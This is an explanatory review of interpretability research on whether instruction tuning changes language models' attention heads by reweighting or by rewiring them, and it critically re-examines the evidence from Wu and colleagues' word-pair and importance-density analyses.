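# Does instruction tuning turn attention heads toward the instruction?

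## Attention heads, instruction tuning, and what reweighting and rewiring mean

Instruction tuning trains a language model that continues text to carry out requests instead. It uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and it adjusts the model's numerical weights without changing its design. Studies have compared models before and after instruction tuning to find out what changes inside them, and many focus on attention heads, the units that carry information from one word of a text to another. For instance, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* that after tuning, heads encode more word relations around instruction verbs, the verbs that name a requested task, such as "write" or "translate".

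There are two broad accounts of such changes. Under reweighting, which some papers call gating, the same heads do the same jobs after tuning, but more or less strongly. Under rewiring, different heads take over a job, heads change jobs, or the connections between heads change. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewired or Gated?* that if tuning only reweights, methods for steering or pruning particular heads in an untuned model should still work on its tuned version, without a new search for the relevant heads.

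### Base models and instruct models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining on a very large body of text improves these predictions and produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, but its continuation of a question may not be an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. An instruct model, which is the base model after instruction tuning, replies that the capital is Paris.

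*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists typical training examples for instruction tuning, such as summarizing an article, translating a sentence into French, and classifying an email as spam or not spam. Each example contains an instruction, the material to work on (the article, sentence or email), and the desired output. The instruction tokens are the tokens that specify the task.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually counts it only over the response. For a prompt x and a response of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

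−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Errors in predicting the instruction therefore don't add to the loss. The instruction affects the loss only by helping the model predict the response, and in a transformer only attention can carry information from the instruction's positions to the response's. This makes attention a natural place to look for the effects of tuning, but attention weights won't necessarily change. The base model's heads may already carry enough information from the instruction, and other parts of the network may alter how the model uses it.

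Instruction tuning also takes small steps. According to the same textbook on human feedback, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically one to two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. Small adjustments to an already capable model make reweighting plausible a priori, though a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later ones.

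Two things complicate comparisons between base and instruct models. One is the chat template, the fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Instruct models are trained with these markers, while base models normally receive plain text. The other is that published instruct models have often gone through more than instruction tuning. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. By 2026, some developers were training several specialist models and then distilling them into one. Comparing a public base model with its public instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. Only studies that use a checkpoint saved directly after instruction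 tuning can attribute a change to instruction tuning alone.

### How an attention head works

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads (eight in the original design) that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

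Each of these components computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream is the only link between layers, so a head in layer 5 affects a head in layer 20 by adding something to the stream that the later head's weights then extract.

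Take one head and one token i, with residual-stream vector xᵢ. The head multiplies xᵢ by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query qᵢ. It multiplies the vector xⱼ of each token j, up to and including i, by a second matrix W_K to get a key kⱼ. A score for each pair follows from the query and the key, and the scores give the attention weights:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when d is large. The second formula, the softmax, makes the weights for token i positive and makes them sum to 1. Tokens after i get a score of minus infinity and so a weight of 0, which prevents a prediction from using later text.

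W_Q and W_K form the query-key part of the head, which decides where it looks. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, form the value-output part, which decides what the head passes on from the tokens it looks at. The head adds the following vector to the residual stream at position i:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts of a head are separable. Researchers can record the attention weights in one run of the model, hold them fixed in a second run, and separately study what passes through them. Tuning can likewise change one part of a head and leave the other unchanged.

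### Four ways for attention to an instruction to rise

Suppose a head gives the verb "translate" more weight in the instruct model than in the base model. The formula for attention weights allows several explanations, and comparing the two weights alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Tuning may have changed the head's own query-key weights, so that the same residual stream now produces a higher score for the verb. In that case, the rise would persist if one gave the tuned head the vectors recorded in the base model.

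The head's input may also have changed. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, which contains everything earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head's output shapes a later head's queries, and K-composition when it shapes the keys. If tuning makes an early component add a stronger "this is a command" signal at the verb's position, every later head whose keys respond to that signal will attend more to the verb, even if tuning never changed that head's own weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive during a run because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the weights that produce the capability sit elsewhere.

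A third possibility is a difference in the input rather than the weights. If researchers wrap the instruct model's prompt in a chat template and give the base model plain text, the two models process different tokens. The template shifts positions and adds markers that receive some of the attention. It also usually puts a marker at the end of the prompt, so the query at the last position comes from a different token. Pandere and colleagues removed this difference by giving both models of each pair identical token sequences with no template, but this meant running the instruct model outside its usual format.

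Finally, the verb's weight can rise because other tokens' scores fall. If the first token of the prompt holds 0.60 of a head's attention, the verb 0.10 and everything else 0.30, lowering only the first token's score by 1 raises the verb's weight to about 0.16. Looking at raw scores helps only partly, because adding the same number to all the scores of one query leaves every weight the same. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the others for that query.

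### Why a higher weight can carry less information

A token's contribution is its attention weight times the vector that the value-output part makes from that token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the contribution's size as the attention weight times the length of that vector.

A worked example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A token has attention weight 0.10, and all other tokens together have 0.90. Its score now rises by 1. Its exponential grows by a factor of about 2.72, and the new weight is

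(0.10 × 2.72) / (0.10 × 2.72 + 0.90) ≈ 0.23

The weight has more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.23. Suppose the vector read from this token had size 2 before tuning, so it contributed 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. If tuning also shrinks the vector to size 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.12. A map of attention weights would show the head attending much more to the token, even though the token now contributes little more than half as much as before.

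This kind of cancellation occurs in trained networks. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older model that encodes text and does not generate answers. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors that those weights multiply were small. Across heads and passages, the weight on separators and the size of their vectors had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. This result doesn't show how instruction verbs behave in a chat model, but it is a reason for caution when interpreting attention weights on chat templates, which also consist of frequent marker tokens with little content of their own. Even the size of a vector is an incomplete measure, because two vectors of equal length can affect the output very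 differently depending on their direction.

### Ablation and activation patching

To learn whether a head matters for the output, researchers intervene on it. One intervention is ablation, which switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. If performance on a task collapses after ablation, the task depended on that component.

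Activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another, is more selective than ablation. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", producing "Paris", and the second processes "The Colosseum is in", producing "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and one position it uses the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Patching holds constant everything the prompts share, such as the language and the kind of question, while ablation cannot separate the effects of those shared features from the effect of the landmark.

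The direction of copying affects the conclusion. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring one of two heads has no effect if the behaviour needs both, and damaging one has no effect if either is enough. The second case occurs in real models, where backup heads can take over when a researcher disables the head that normally produces the behaviour. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked less than a third as important as it was.

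A variant, path patching, lets the copied activation reach only one chosen later component. Researchers use it to test the connection between two heads rather than the importance of either one. A circuit is the set of heads and other components that together carry out a task, along with the connections between them. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a part of the network's full computational graph.

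### Three axes for reweighting and rewiring

With these tools it is possible to say more exactly what the two accounts claim. They differ on three axes.

To test whether instruction tuning changes which heads matter for a task, researchers rank the heads of the base model and the instruct model by importance and compare the top of each ranking. The usual measure is head overlap, the number of heads in both top lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share five have an overlap of 0.33. High overlap is evidence for reweighting. However, a head that moves from eleventh place to ninth counts as a new member of the top ten even though its importance may hardly have changed, so a gradual shift in strengths can look like a change in which heads matter.

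A head's job is what it does with a given input. The input must be held fixed because a head may behave differently on real prompts only because earlier layers feed it something new. The clean test gives the base and tuned versions of a head the same recorded residual stream, then compares which tokens they attend to and what they write. Under reweighting, the tuned head attends to the same tokens and writes in the same direction, but more or less strongly. A head that copied the material before tuning and copies the name of the target language afterwards has changed its job.

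Describing how heads connect means identifying which components depend on which others. There are far more connections than heads. Pandere and colleagues worked with between 87,000 and 390,000 connections in models of three to four billion parameters. At that scale, researchers estimate the importance of most connections from gradients instead of testing each one directly.

An invented case shows that these axes can give different verdicts. A small model translates single words, and the prompt is "Translate to French: cat". Three heads matter:

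- Head A, in an early layer, reads the verb and writes a task signal.
- Head B, in a middle layer, finds the word "cat" and copies it forward.
- Head C, in a late layer, combines the task signal with the copied word and promotes the answer "chat".

In the base model, head B depends on head A. The task signal adds 1 to the score of "cat" in head B, which raises the weight of "cat" from 0.36 to 0.60. Without the signal, translation would often fail. The important connections are A to B, A to C and B to C.

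Tuning now changes only a feed-forward network between heads A and B, which learns to write its own strong signal at the word after a colon. Head B's weight on "cat" rises to 0.99, and removing head A's signal lowers it only to 0.97. A connection from the feed-forward network to B has largely replaced the one from A to B.

The same three heads matter in both models, so head overlap is 1. Each head's weights are unchanged, so it does the same thing with a given input as before. But only two of the four connections that matter in either model matter in both, so connection overlap is 0.5. A study would therefore report reweighting if it compared heads, but could report partial rewiring if it traced connections. If tuning instead made head B copy "French" rather than "cat", and the model still failed without head B, head overlap would again be 1 even though head B's function had changed.

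A study's conclusion therefore depends on which axis it measures and where it sets the boundary between categories. Pandere and colleagues, for example, use the overlap of heads to decide between gating and rewiring, and use connections only to sort the gating cases into subtypes. Such a rule is fine as long as readers know about it.

### What the two accounts predict

Five kinds of test can help us choose between these accounts. The table shows the result to expect under each account in a clear case.

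| Test | If tuning reweights | If tuning rewires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Heads favour the same word pairs as before, with higher or lower scores | Some heads favour new word pairs, or their output weights line up with different later heads |
| Measuring attention on prompts | Heads that already gave weight to instruction tokens give more or less of it | Heads that gave instruction tokens almost nothing now give them a large share |
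| Ablating heads | Removing the same heads harms the task in both models, by different amounts | Removing the base model's key heads does little harm to the instruct model, and removing other heads does a lot |
| Comparing circuits | Heads and connections overlap strongly, and their strengths differ | Heads, or the connections between them, overlap weakly |
| Moving weights from the instruct model into the base model | Single components restore part of the tuned behaviour, and the base model's own later heads carry it through | Single components restore little, and the behaviour returns only when connected components move together |

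Real results are seldom this clear. A head's weights can show what it would do with an input, but not whether it ever receives that input. In the invented case above, comparing the three heads' weights would have revealed no change. Measured attention is closer to what happens on a prompt, but it doesn't separate the four causes of a higher attention weight or show the size of what passes through the head. Ablation gives evidence about causes, but backup heads may hide a component's importance in one model and not in the other. If tuning strengthened a backup head, the head it supports would seem to have lost its role, and a researcher could mistake reweighting for rewiring.

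Moving weights between models addresses a question that the other tests leave open, namely which of the changed weights produce the new behaviour. Sun and colleagues copy the tuned weights of one component into the base model, keep the prompt fixed, and compute the share of the gap between the models that the copy closes:

recovery = (F(base with the copied weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

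F measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the state that an instruction produces in the tuned model. If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the copy, copying the component recovers a quarter of the gap. For an attention head, the copy includes only the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share their keys and values. It can therefore miss changes that tuning made to the key or value weights.

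Low recovery from single components is the hardest of these results to interpret because both rewiring and reweighting can explain it. A new connection may need changes at both ends before it has any effect, while reweighting may be spread over hundreds of heads, with each change too slight to show up alone. Copying groups of components can help tell them apart. If a group's recovery is roughly the sum of its members' separate recoveries, many small adjustments are the more likely explanation, but if it is far greater, the group contains parts that depend on one another. Reweighting can also be tested without the tuned weights. If it fully explains the effect of tuning, multiplying the outputs of the base model's heads by suitable constants should produce the tuned behaviour.

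## Reading the weights: do heads encode more about instruction verbs?

Researchers can compare a head's weights before and after tuning without running either model on a prompt. Wu and colleagues (NAACL 2024) did this for all the heads of two model families, and their paper is the main source of the claim that instruction tuning teaches heads about instruction verbs. Researchers still rely on it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, cite it among studies of the mechanisms behind instruction following, before searching for such heads themselves. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) presents Wu and colleagues' results as a sign of "deep representational changes rather than superficial formatting shifts".

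The models are LLaMA and its tuned version Vicuna, and Mistral and its tuned version Mistral-Instruct. All four have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so they are small and old by current standards. Vicuna is useful here because its developers trained LLaMA on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT and added no preference training, so the differences between the two models come from supervised tuning alone.

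### From weights to word pairs

A head's score for two tokens depends on their residual-stream vectors, which exist only when the model processes a text. To get around this, Wu and colleagues replace each vector with the word's input embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up for a word before the first layer. With E(a) for the embedding of word a, the score becomes

s(a, b) ∝ Σ_d (E(a) · W_Q[d]) × (E(b) · W_K[d])

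W_Q[d] and W_K[d] are the d-th columns of the head's query and key matrices. Wu and colleagues call these columns neurons, so a LLaMA head has 128 query neurons and 128 key neurons. Under the formula, a head favours a pair of words if many of its query neurons respond to one word while the matching key neurons respond to the other.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of reading weights through embeddings, working mostly with GPT-2. For a given head, they score all pairs of vocabulary items and list the highest-scoring pairs. They also trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the resulting changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. This produced words that express opinions about films, which shows that weight changes can reveal what a model was tuned on.

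Wu and colleagues found that listing the top-scoring pairs of a whole head gave redundant results, and they built the list from its neurons instead:

1. For each query neuron, they collect the 100 words that activate it most, and do the same for the matching key neuron.
2. They pair words across the two lists, but keep a pair only if the words tend to occur together in ordinary text. They judge this with GloVe, an older set of word vectors derived from co-occurrence counts. A pair's similarity must lie well above what either word typically has with 1,000 frequent words (the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations).
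3. They count how many of the head's neuron pairs produce each word pair. The 100 most frequent pairs describe the head.

The second step includes a filter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated groups of words, so most unfiltered pairs would be meaningless. Even with the filter, the lists are hard to interpret. Heads in Vicuna's last layer pair "outcome" with "prediction", "api" with "github", and "howard" with "matthew". Wu and colleagues concede that although many pairs make sense individually, a head's full list does not reduce to a concise concept.

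The filter also limits what the method can find. "Translate" and "French" could pass it because they occur together in ordinary text, but a link from the end of a prompt back to "translate" could not, since punctuation and template markers have no such relation to the verb. The method would therefore miss the kind of link through which an instruction could influence the response.

Each pair also has a direction, from the query word to the key word it attends to. Wu and colleagues count pairs "about that verb", apparently whether the verb is the query or the key. If a head's list gains pairs with "write" as the query word, the head has become more inclined to attend from "write" to other words. An increase in pairs about a verb therefore need not mean that other positions attend more to it.

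### How much tuning changed the lists

Wu and colleagues measure how much tuning changes a head by computing the overlap between its word-pair lists from before and after tuning, using the same formula as head overlap, and subtracting the result from one. For heads, the change rises from about 31% in LLaMA's lowest layers to about 36% in the highest, with a peak in layers 21 to 28. For single neuron pairs, it rises from 20.5% to 23%. They conclude that tuning changes neurons marginally and heads significantly.

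The percentages are larger than the share of pairs a head replaces. If two lists of 100 pairs share 78, their union contains 122 pairs, and the change is 1 − 78/122, or 36%. Even in the layers that change most, a head keeps about 78 of its 100 pairs. In the lowest layers it keeps about 82, and a single neuron pair keeps 87 to 89.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between neurons and heads reflects a real difference. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the variety of what neurons encode. A simpler explanation is that a head's list depends on counts, and in the first version a word pair needed only two neuron pairs to qualify, so a slight change in one neuron can add or remove a word pair. A baseline such as the change in the lists after the same amount of further training on ordinary text would help, but the paper has none.

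### Instruction verbs against other verbs

The claim about instruction verbs comes from a separate count. For each verb, Wu and colleagues take the heads in which the number of word pairs with that verb changed during tuning, and compute the share in which the number rose. They average this share separately over instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify", and over a control group of verbs that are frequent in general English. A value of 50% means as many heads gained pairs as lost them.

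The February 2024 version used 35 instruction verbs and 1,000 general verbs, and reported results for LLaMA in eight groups of layers. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Layers | Instruction verbs (%) | General verbs (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 78.46 ± 23.91 | 52.45 ± 35.30 | 0.0005 |
| 5–8 | 66.89 ± 23.82 | 48.42 ± 32.71 | 0.0045 |
| 9–12 | 66.23 ± 28.85 | 51.15 ± 32.88 | 0.0420 |
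| 13–16 | 64.39 ± 25.85 | 50.11 ± 32.06 | 0.0285 |
| 17–20 | 58.25 ± 40.52 | 53.50 ± 31.61 | 0.6181 |
| 21–24 | 51.03 ± 31.58 | 51.46 ± 31.57 | 0.9531 |
| 25–28 | 39.19 ± 31.37 | 52.32 ± 32.22 | 0.0960 |
| 29–32 | 50.49 ± 36.01 | 50.58 ± 31.65 | 0.9919 |

General verbs stay close to 50% at every depth, as expected if tuning had no systematic effect on them. Instruction verbs start far above 50% and decline with depth.

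For the final version, Wu and colleagues extended the lists to 45 instruction verbs and 3,000 general verbs, merged the layers into four groups, and added Mistral. In LLaMA's layers 1 to 8, the share was 65.96% for instruction verbs and 49.61% for general verbs (p = 0.005). In Mistral's layers 1 to 8, the shares were 68.92% and 52.72% (p = 0.011). The other six comparisons, three for each family, were not significant, including the one for LLaMA's layers 9 to 16, which had been significant at the 0.05 level in February.

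The 65.96% is the share of heads that gained pairs with an instruction verb, out of only those heads whose number of pairs changed. It doesn't measure how many heads changed or by how much. Layers 1 to 8 of LLaMA contain 256 heads. If tuning changed the number of pairs with "translate" in only 30 of them, and 20 gained and 10 lost, the share would be 67%, even though 226 heads did not change for this verb. The share would be the same if only three heads changed and two of them gained. A head that goes from one pair to two also counts as much as a head that goes from one to twenty.

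The first version instead measured the proportion of heads that had no pair with a verb before tuning and at least one afterwards. For LLaMA's layers 1 to 8, this was 28.78% for instruction verbs and 14.53% for general verbs (p = 0.018). Because this measure counts only gains, it would rise even if the lists just became less stable around instruction verbs, with as many heads losing them as gaining them. The later versions fixed this by counting losses too, and the effect in the lowest layers remained.

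### How strong the statistical evidence is

With eight independent comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625. In the final version, only the result for LLaMA's layers 1 to 8 meets this stricter threshold.

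This is somewhat too strict for the Mistral result. Wu and colleagues already had reason to expect an effect in the lowest layers when they added that family, and a single test of that expectation at p = 0.011 would count as a successful replication. The gap is also about 16 percentage points in both families. Overall, there seems to be decent evidence for an effect in the lowest quarter of the network and very little for an effect anywhere else.

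In the higher layers, the evidence leans slightly the other way. In the February table, instruction verbs fall to 39% in layers 25 to 28, below the general verbs. The first version had a similar reversal in the last group of layers, with 10.91% for instruction verbs and 14.63% for general verbs (p = 0.078). That was significant at the 0.1 threshold Wu and colleagues used then, but they mentioned only the two lower groups in which instruction verbs were ahead. Neither reversal passes a corrected threshold.

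The p-values probably overstate the evidence because they treat verbs as independent observations. Verbs with related meanings have similar embeddings, so a change to one neuron can add both "write" and "compose" to the same list. The data for all the verbs also come from only one pair of models per family. The share varies widely between verbs, too. In layers 5 to 8, an instruction verb one standard deviation below the average has a share of 43%, meaning that more heads lost pairs with it than gained them.

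Word frequency could also explain the difference between the two groups of verbs. Wu and colleagues took their instruction verbs from instruction datasets and their general verbs from general English, so the groups differ in how often they occur in the tuning data as well as in their role in prompts. Verbs like "write" and "create" are common in a chatbot's training conversations, in the responses as well as the requests. If tuning strengthens relations around any word that is common in its data, instruction verbs would stand out even if the model never treated them as instructions. Comparing them with general verbs that are equally frequent in the tuning data would separate these explanations, as would comparing them with nouns that are common in chats but don't name a task.

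The abstract of the first version located the new word relations "particularly in the lower and middle layers". By publication, the evidence had narrowed to the lowest layers, but the published abstract doesn't mention layers. It says only that tuning encourages heads to capture more word relations about instruction verbs, so a reader who knows only this abstract will think the finding is more general than it is.

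### Whether embeddings can stand in for what a head reads

Replacing the residual stream with input embeddings is nearly exact in the first layer, because a head's input there is the embeddings themselves, apart from normalization and the treatment of position. By layer 20, the vector at the position of "translate" also contains what 19 layers of heads and feed-forward networks have added, including information from the words before it.

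Several measurements show that hidden vectors retain less of the original token embedding in deeper layers. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) traced token vectors through a transformer and found that their alignment with the original embeddings had dropped substantially by the middle layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up the vocabulary items closest to each hidden vector and concluded that from layer 8 on, the vectors could no longer be interpreted in terms of the embedding. That layer number is specific to the model tested and doesn't carry over to LLaMA. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares what each layer writes with what is already in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, much of the first half of the model tends to erase existing content, and layers begin to strengthen it only around the middle.

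*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recover a word's identity from a model's internal vectors. Accuracy was highest in early layers, but in the middle layers it was still around 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the outputs of attention heads. So the input to a deep head could still contain the word's identity. This doesn't establish that the information remains in the directions of the original embedding, where Wu and colleagues look for it, because a trained classifier can find it in any direction.

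*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) offers the best defence of reading weights through embeddings. It studies the value-output part of heads and scores each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head scores highly on that relation if its weights map countries to their capitals, such as "France" to "Paris" and "Egypt" to "Cairo". In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores correlated with what heads wrote when the model ran, at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. The paper also tested removing the heads with the highest scores for a relation. For capitals, this cut accuracy from 0.97 to 0 and hardly changed accuracy on control tasks, whereas removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 0.95. Most of the heads it found were in the middle and upper layers, where the embedding should be a poor guide.

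This makes it hard to dismiss the approach itself. But the result is about what heads write, while Wu and colleagues used the weights to study where heads attend. They did not check their word pairs by testing whether a head with many pairs for "translate" attends differently when the word appears in a prompt, or by removing heads. The query-key weights may also be harder to interpret. *VISIT* (2023) suggests that queries and keys may be in a different space from the rest of the model, since a head uses them only to compute attention scores and never adds them to the residual stream.

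Elhelo and Geva also warn about lists of top scores. Words with long embedding vectors get high scores from almost any weights, so they can crowd out the words that a head treats specially. In GPT-2 XL, a head's highest-scoring mappings had almost no overlap (0.01 on average) with its mappings for the words it acts on most strongly. Much of this bias should cancel when a base model is compared with its tuned version, because their embeddings are nearly the same. Some of it remains because Vicuna's developers updated all of LLaMA's weights, including the embeddings. If the embedding of "write" grew slightly longer, the word could enter lists throughout the network without a change to any head, provided the lists for Vicuna use Vicuna's own embeddings.

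### Why the effect appears in the lowest layers

Overall, the word-pair lists change more in deeper layers, while the effect on instruction verbs appears only in the lowest layers. Other evidence also suggests that tuning makes the most difference in later layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the internal vectors of Gemma 2 9B before and after tuning. The two versions were similar at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following.

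These findings can be reconciled. A model has to recognize an instruction before it can carry it out, and the lowest layers are a plausible place for recognizing a verb. A small change there would alter the input to every later layer, so the internal vectors could diverge most near the last layer even if the decisive change was in the lowest ones. On this account, tuning makes a few heads in the low layers more sensitive to instruction verbs, and the larger changes in higher layers affect other things, such as the form of the answer.

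But the pattern could also come from the method, because word pairs describe heads well in the lowest layers and progressively worse higher up. Even if tuning strengthened relations around instruction verbs at every depth, the method would detect this only in the lowest layers. In the upper layers, the word-pair lists would still change, since any change in weights reshuffles them, but the changes would look random with respect to verbs, and the share of gaining heads would be near 50%. That is close to what the table shows for layers 17 to 24 and 29 to 32. One could test this by repeating the analysis with each word's average residual-stream vector at a given layer in place of its input embedding. If the effect then appeared in the upper layers, its absence from the original results would be an artefact of the method.

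### Whether the response depends more on the instruction

Wu and colleagues also measured importance density, which is how strongly a response depends on the words of the prompt. This measure involves running the models and describes the whole network rather than its heads.

It starts with the importance of prompt token n for response token m, defined as the drop in the probability of that response token when the prompt token is missing:

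I(n, m) = p(yₘ | full context) − p(yₘ | context without token n)

Computing this directly would take a separate run for every prompt token, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from gradients. Next they compare each token with the most important prompt token for the same response token, and discard everything up to 70% of that maximum:

S(n, m) = max(0, ⌈10 × I(n, m) / maxₖ I(k, m)⌉ − 7)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so S is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The density of a prompt token then combines its scores over the whole response:

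a(n) = Σₘ S(n, m) / (Σₘ S(n, m)⁴)^(1/4)

The division rewards tokens whose influence is spread out. A token that scores 3 for a single response token has a density of 3/3 = 1. A token that scores 1 for three response tokens has the same total, but a density of 3/3^(1/4), or about 2.28. (Wu and colleagues describe this property the wrong way round, as favouring the token with the higher maximum, but the formula fits their stated aim of finding words that matter throughout a response.)

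They marked the instruction sentences by hand in 632 prompts from three test sets and labelled each response as following the instruction or not. A response could count as following even if it was incomplete or factually wrong. They then applied the measure to these prompts. The table gives the average density of the instruction words.

| Test set | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
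|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

Vicuna's responses depended more broadly on the instruction words when it followed the instruction than when it didn't, and this difference is significant in all three sets (p < 0.001). Vicuna's responses also depended on these words more than LLaMA's did, clearly so for Self-Instruct and LIMA but not for MT-Bench (p = 0.08), the smallest set, with 80 prompts.

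This is stronger evidence that tuning makes a model use the instruction than the word pairs are, because it measures an effect on the output. But each model's density is calculated from its own responses. LLaMA often repeats the prompt or drifts off topic, and such text would depend less on the instruction whichever model processed it. Scoring both models on the same response would isolate the effect of tuning. The first version of the paper does this for a single prompt with a reference answer, and the instruction words stand out more in Vicuna, but the paper reports no averages for this comparison.

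Wu and colleagues describe two cases where density is misleading. In one, Vicuna was asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, and it repeated the question's wording over and over. The instruction words scored highly because the response kept copying them. In the other, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence acceptably, but the influential tokens were the first three words of the prompt and the labels "Input:" and "Output:", not the verb "rewrite". So a model can follow an instruction without a strong measured dependence on the verb that names the task.

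Density also can't show where the change occurs. A response may depend more on the instruction because heads attend to it more, because they pass on more information from it, or because feed-forward networks make better use of that information. The paper has some evidence for the last possibility. Wu and colleagues extracted 300 main directions from the weights of each feed-forward network, listed the words closest to each, and had ChatGPT name the concept behind the words and the tasks it could serve. In the LLaMA family, the share of concepts useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.1% after tuning and for coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while translation fell slightly. In Mistral, coding rose from 29.7% to 31.9% and math from 4.8% to 5.3%. The proportions of different kinds of linguistic knowledge, such as meaning and grammar, hardly changed. These shifts are small, and their p-values are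 based on variation across five repeats of ChatGPT's labelling, which measures the consistency of the labels rather than the reliability of the change. Still, they suggest that tuning adjusts feed-forward networks as well as attention.

### New pairs or stronger old ones

The word-pair result could reflect either rewiring or reweighting. Heads gain pairs that they didn't have before tuning, but as with rankings of heads, even a small move across the cutoff counts as a gain. If "write" and "essay" are in 98th place after tuning, the pair may have been in 103rd place before, or in 40,000th. Reweighting predicts mostly small moves and rewiring some large ones, but Wu and colleagues report only which pairs are in the lists.

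The results they report lean toward reweighting, since most of each list remains after tuning. They also describe one neuron pair in the last layers that links computer terms in LLaMA, such as "backend" with "authentication". In Vicuna, the same neuron pair has more such links, such as "GPU" with "motherboard", and no longer links unrelated words like "dense" and "bright". They take this as a sign that tuning sharpens what neurons already encode, but it is a single example, and some of the new word pairs make no sense, such as "mongo" with "staat".

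Even a full ranking of word pairs would describe only the query-key part of a head, not what information the head passes on or which later components use its output. It is also unknown whether the heads that gained instruction verbs attend to those verbs in an actual prompt. Other researchers have approached this question by measuring how far attention diverges between LLaMA and its tuned versions on real text.

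## Watching attention on real prompts

Wu and colleagues' word pairs describe what a head would favour if its input were plain word embeddings. To see where heads attend in practice, researchers run the models on text and record the attention weights. Some of these studies record attention between the words of a sentence that follows an instruction, and others record attention to everything the user wrote or to a document that comes with a question. These measurements are closely related to whether tuning raises attention to the instruction, but most don't test it directly.

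### LLaMA and its tuned versions on the same sentences

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA with two tuned versions, Vicuna and Alpaca, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca is LLaMA trained further on 52,000 instruction examples generated by GPT-3. The researchers gave each model about 150 sentences from five English science articles, one at a time, and recorded how much each word attended to itself and to the words before it.

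Within each layer they averaged the weights over all heads. They also dropped the start token, which precedes every text, and rescaled the remaining weights so that each word's attention again summed to 1. To compare two models, they computed

D(A, B) = ½ Σᵢ [KL(Aᵢ ‖ Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ ‖ Aᵢ)]

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

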